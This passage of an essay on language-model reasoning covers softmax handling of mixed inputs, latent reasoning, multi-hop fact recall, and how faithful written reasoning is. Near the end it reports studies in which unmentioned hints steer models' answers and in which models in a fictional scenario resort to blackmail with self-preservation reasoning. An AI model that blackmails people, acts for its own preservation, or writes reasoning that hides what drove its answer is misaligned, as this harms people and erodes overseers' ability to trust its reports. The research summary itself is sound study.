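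Training seems to be part of the cause. Backour scored how well networks preserved mixtures of two words, on a scale from 0, where the larger share took over completely, to 1, where the proportions stayed the same. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.13, while untrained networks with the same design averaged 0.61. Larger trained models generally did worse than smaller ones.

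Even a network that kept the mixture perfectly would run into trouble with softmax. Suppose that the input is a share $w$ of "Tuesday" and $1-w$ of "Wednesday". Each word makes its own next word more likely than the other's, by odds of $e^L$ to 1. If the network averages the logits in proportion to the shares, the first option's share after the next step, $w'$, is given by

$$\ln\frac{w'}{1-w'} = L(2w-1)$$

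With $L = 4$, the odds for each word's own continuation are about 55 to 1. Starting from $w = 0.7$, the right-hand side is 1.6 and the new share is 0.83. Repeating the calculation gives the first row of the table.

| Strength of preference | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| L = 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Above $L = 2$, the leading option comes to dominate. Below it, the shares drift towards one half, so the model also loses the information about which option was more likely. Mixing the probabilities themselves would keep the leading option from dominating. With $L = 4$, its share would be about 0.69 after one step. In the models that Backour measured, $L$ was mostly above 2.

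These failures show that giving a network its token probabilities is not enough to make it reason with them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because the models were not trained on mixed inputs. The same model might handle the sentence "It is probably Tuesday, but it could be Wednesday" well.

Another method, Coconut, trains models to reason without words. It feeds the final vector at each step back as the next input, so the model doesn't choose a token during these steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles that require following a path through invented categories. In models that had already learned to predict text, removing all the wordless steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the models had learned to find the answer directly from the question. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous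 Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites related experiments in which such models did not benefit from seeing several valid lines of reasoning in training.

Small models trained from scratch with Coconut were different. One with two layers was right 94.5 percent of the time with the wordless steps and 13.8 percent without them. Its intermediate states also showed uncertainty between the correct next step and other possible ones. A transformer can therefore learn to carry alternatives forward when its training requires it, even if ordinary language models mostly do not.

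### Combining facts without writing

Stich's test of integration is whether a person can combine a belief with almost any other. A simple version for a model's stored facts is a question such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To answer immediately, without writing the director's name, the model has to retrieve the director and use that to retrieve the birth year. This should be easier than carrying doubt through an argument, because it involves no degrees of confidence.

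In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off and asked models questions that required combining facts each model already knew separately. Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two facts correctly 37 to 64 percent of the time. With four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12 percent of the time.

The same models were right every time when the prompt contained the two facts, even though it used invented names for the people and things and included 16 irrelevant chains of facts. But having the information in the prompt does not always help this much. Given a list of connections in a random network, the models almost always named a direct neighbour of a point correctly, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time.

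The depth limit may partly explain the difficulty with stored facts, since the director's name may emerge only after the layers that could have used it to retrieve a birth year. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research in which a network had retrieved the intermediate fact but higher layers often failed to use it.

Training experiments suggest that models do not learn this ability easily. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow a link to a person and then retrieve that person's year of birth. The first sign of success came in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on invented facts and tested them on questions that required combining two of those facts. The item linking the two facts had not appeared in any such question during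 training, and a standard transformer answered almost none of the test questions correctly.

Zhang and Chen then changed the design so that the network ran twice and took the intermediate item into the second run as if it were a written word. Two of three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

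The stored facts in Detkov and colleagues' experiment count as neglected rather than isolated by the standard of hints, because once the model has written the director's name, it only has to answer a question about one fact, which the researchers had already checked it could do. It would be too demanding to count a state as a belief only if the model can combine it with others without writing, since this would exclude much of what models know about the world. But written reasoning helps the model use a fact by putting that fact into the text. When the model writes "The meeting is on Tuesday", it puts the conclusion of the first step into the text without the 0.7 probability.

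### How far to trust written reasoning

If confidence has to pass through the text, it matters whether the text reliably records what influenced the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain option. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more likely to give the wrong answer. For each question, they found a solution that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

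They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the solution, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall, and the text containing those choices then influenced the continuations. The word "Wait" was 30 percent less common when the model had seen the hint.

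Reasons that a model mentions may have little influence on its decisions. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and resampled the reasoning until statements about self-preservation no longer appeared. This hardly changed the models' decisions, while removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning usually had less effect than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point. Theron's inserted percentages may therefore underestimate how much a model would respond to its own doubts.

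A model's uncertainty could affect which facts it uses later or whether it checks a calculation, even if the text it writes sounds confident and never mentions the uncertainty. A model could also write "I'm not certain" because people often write this at such points, regardless of the probability it gave the previous step.
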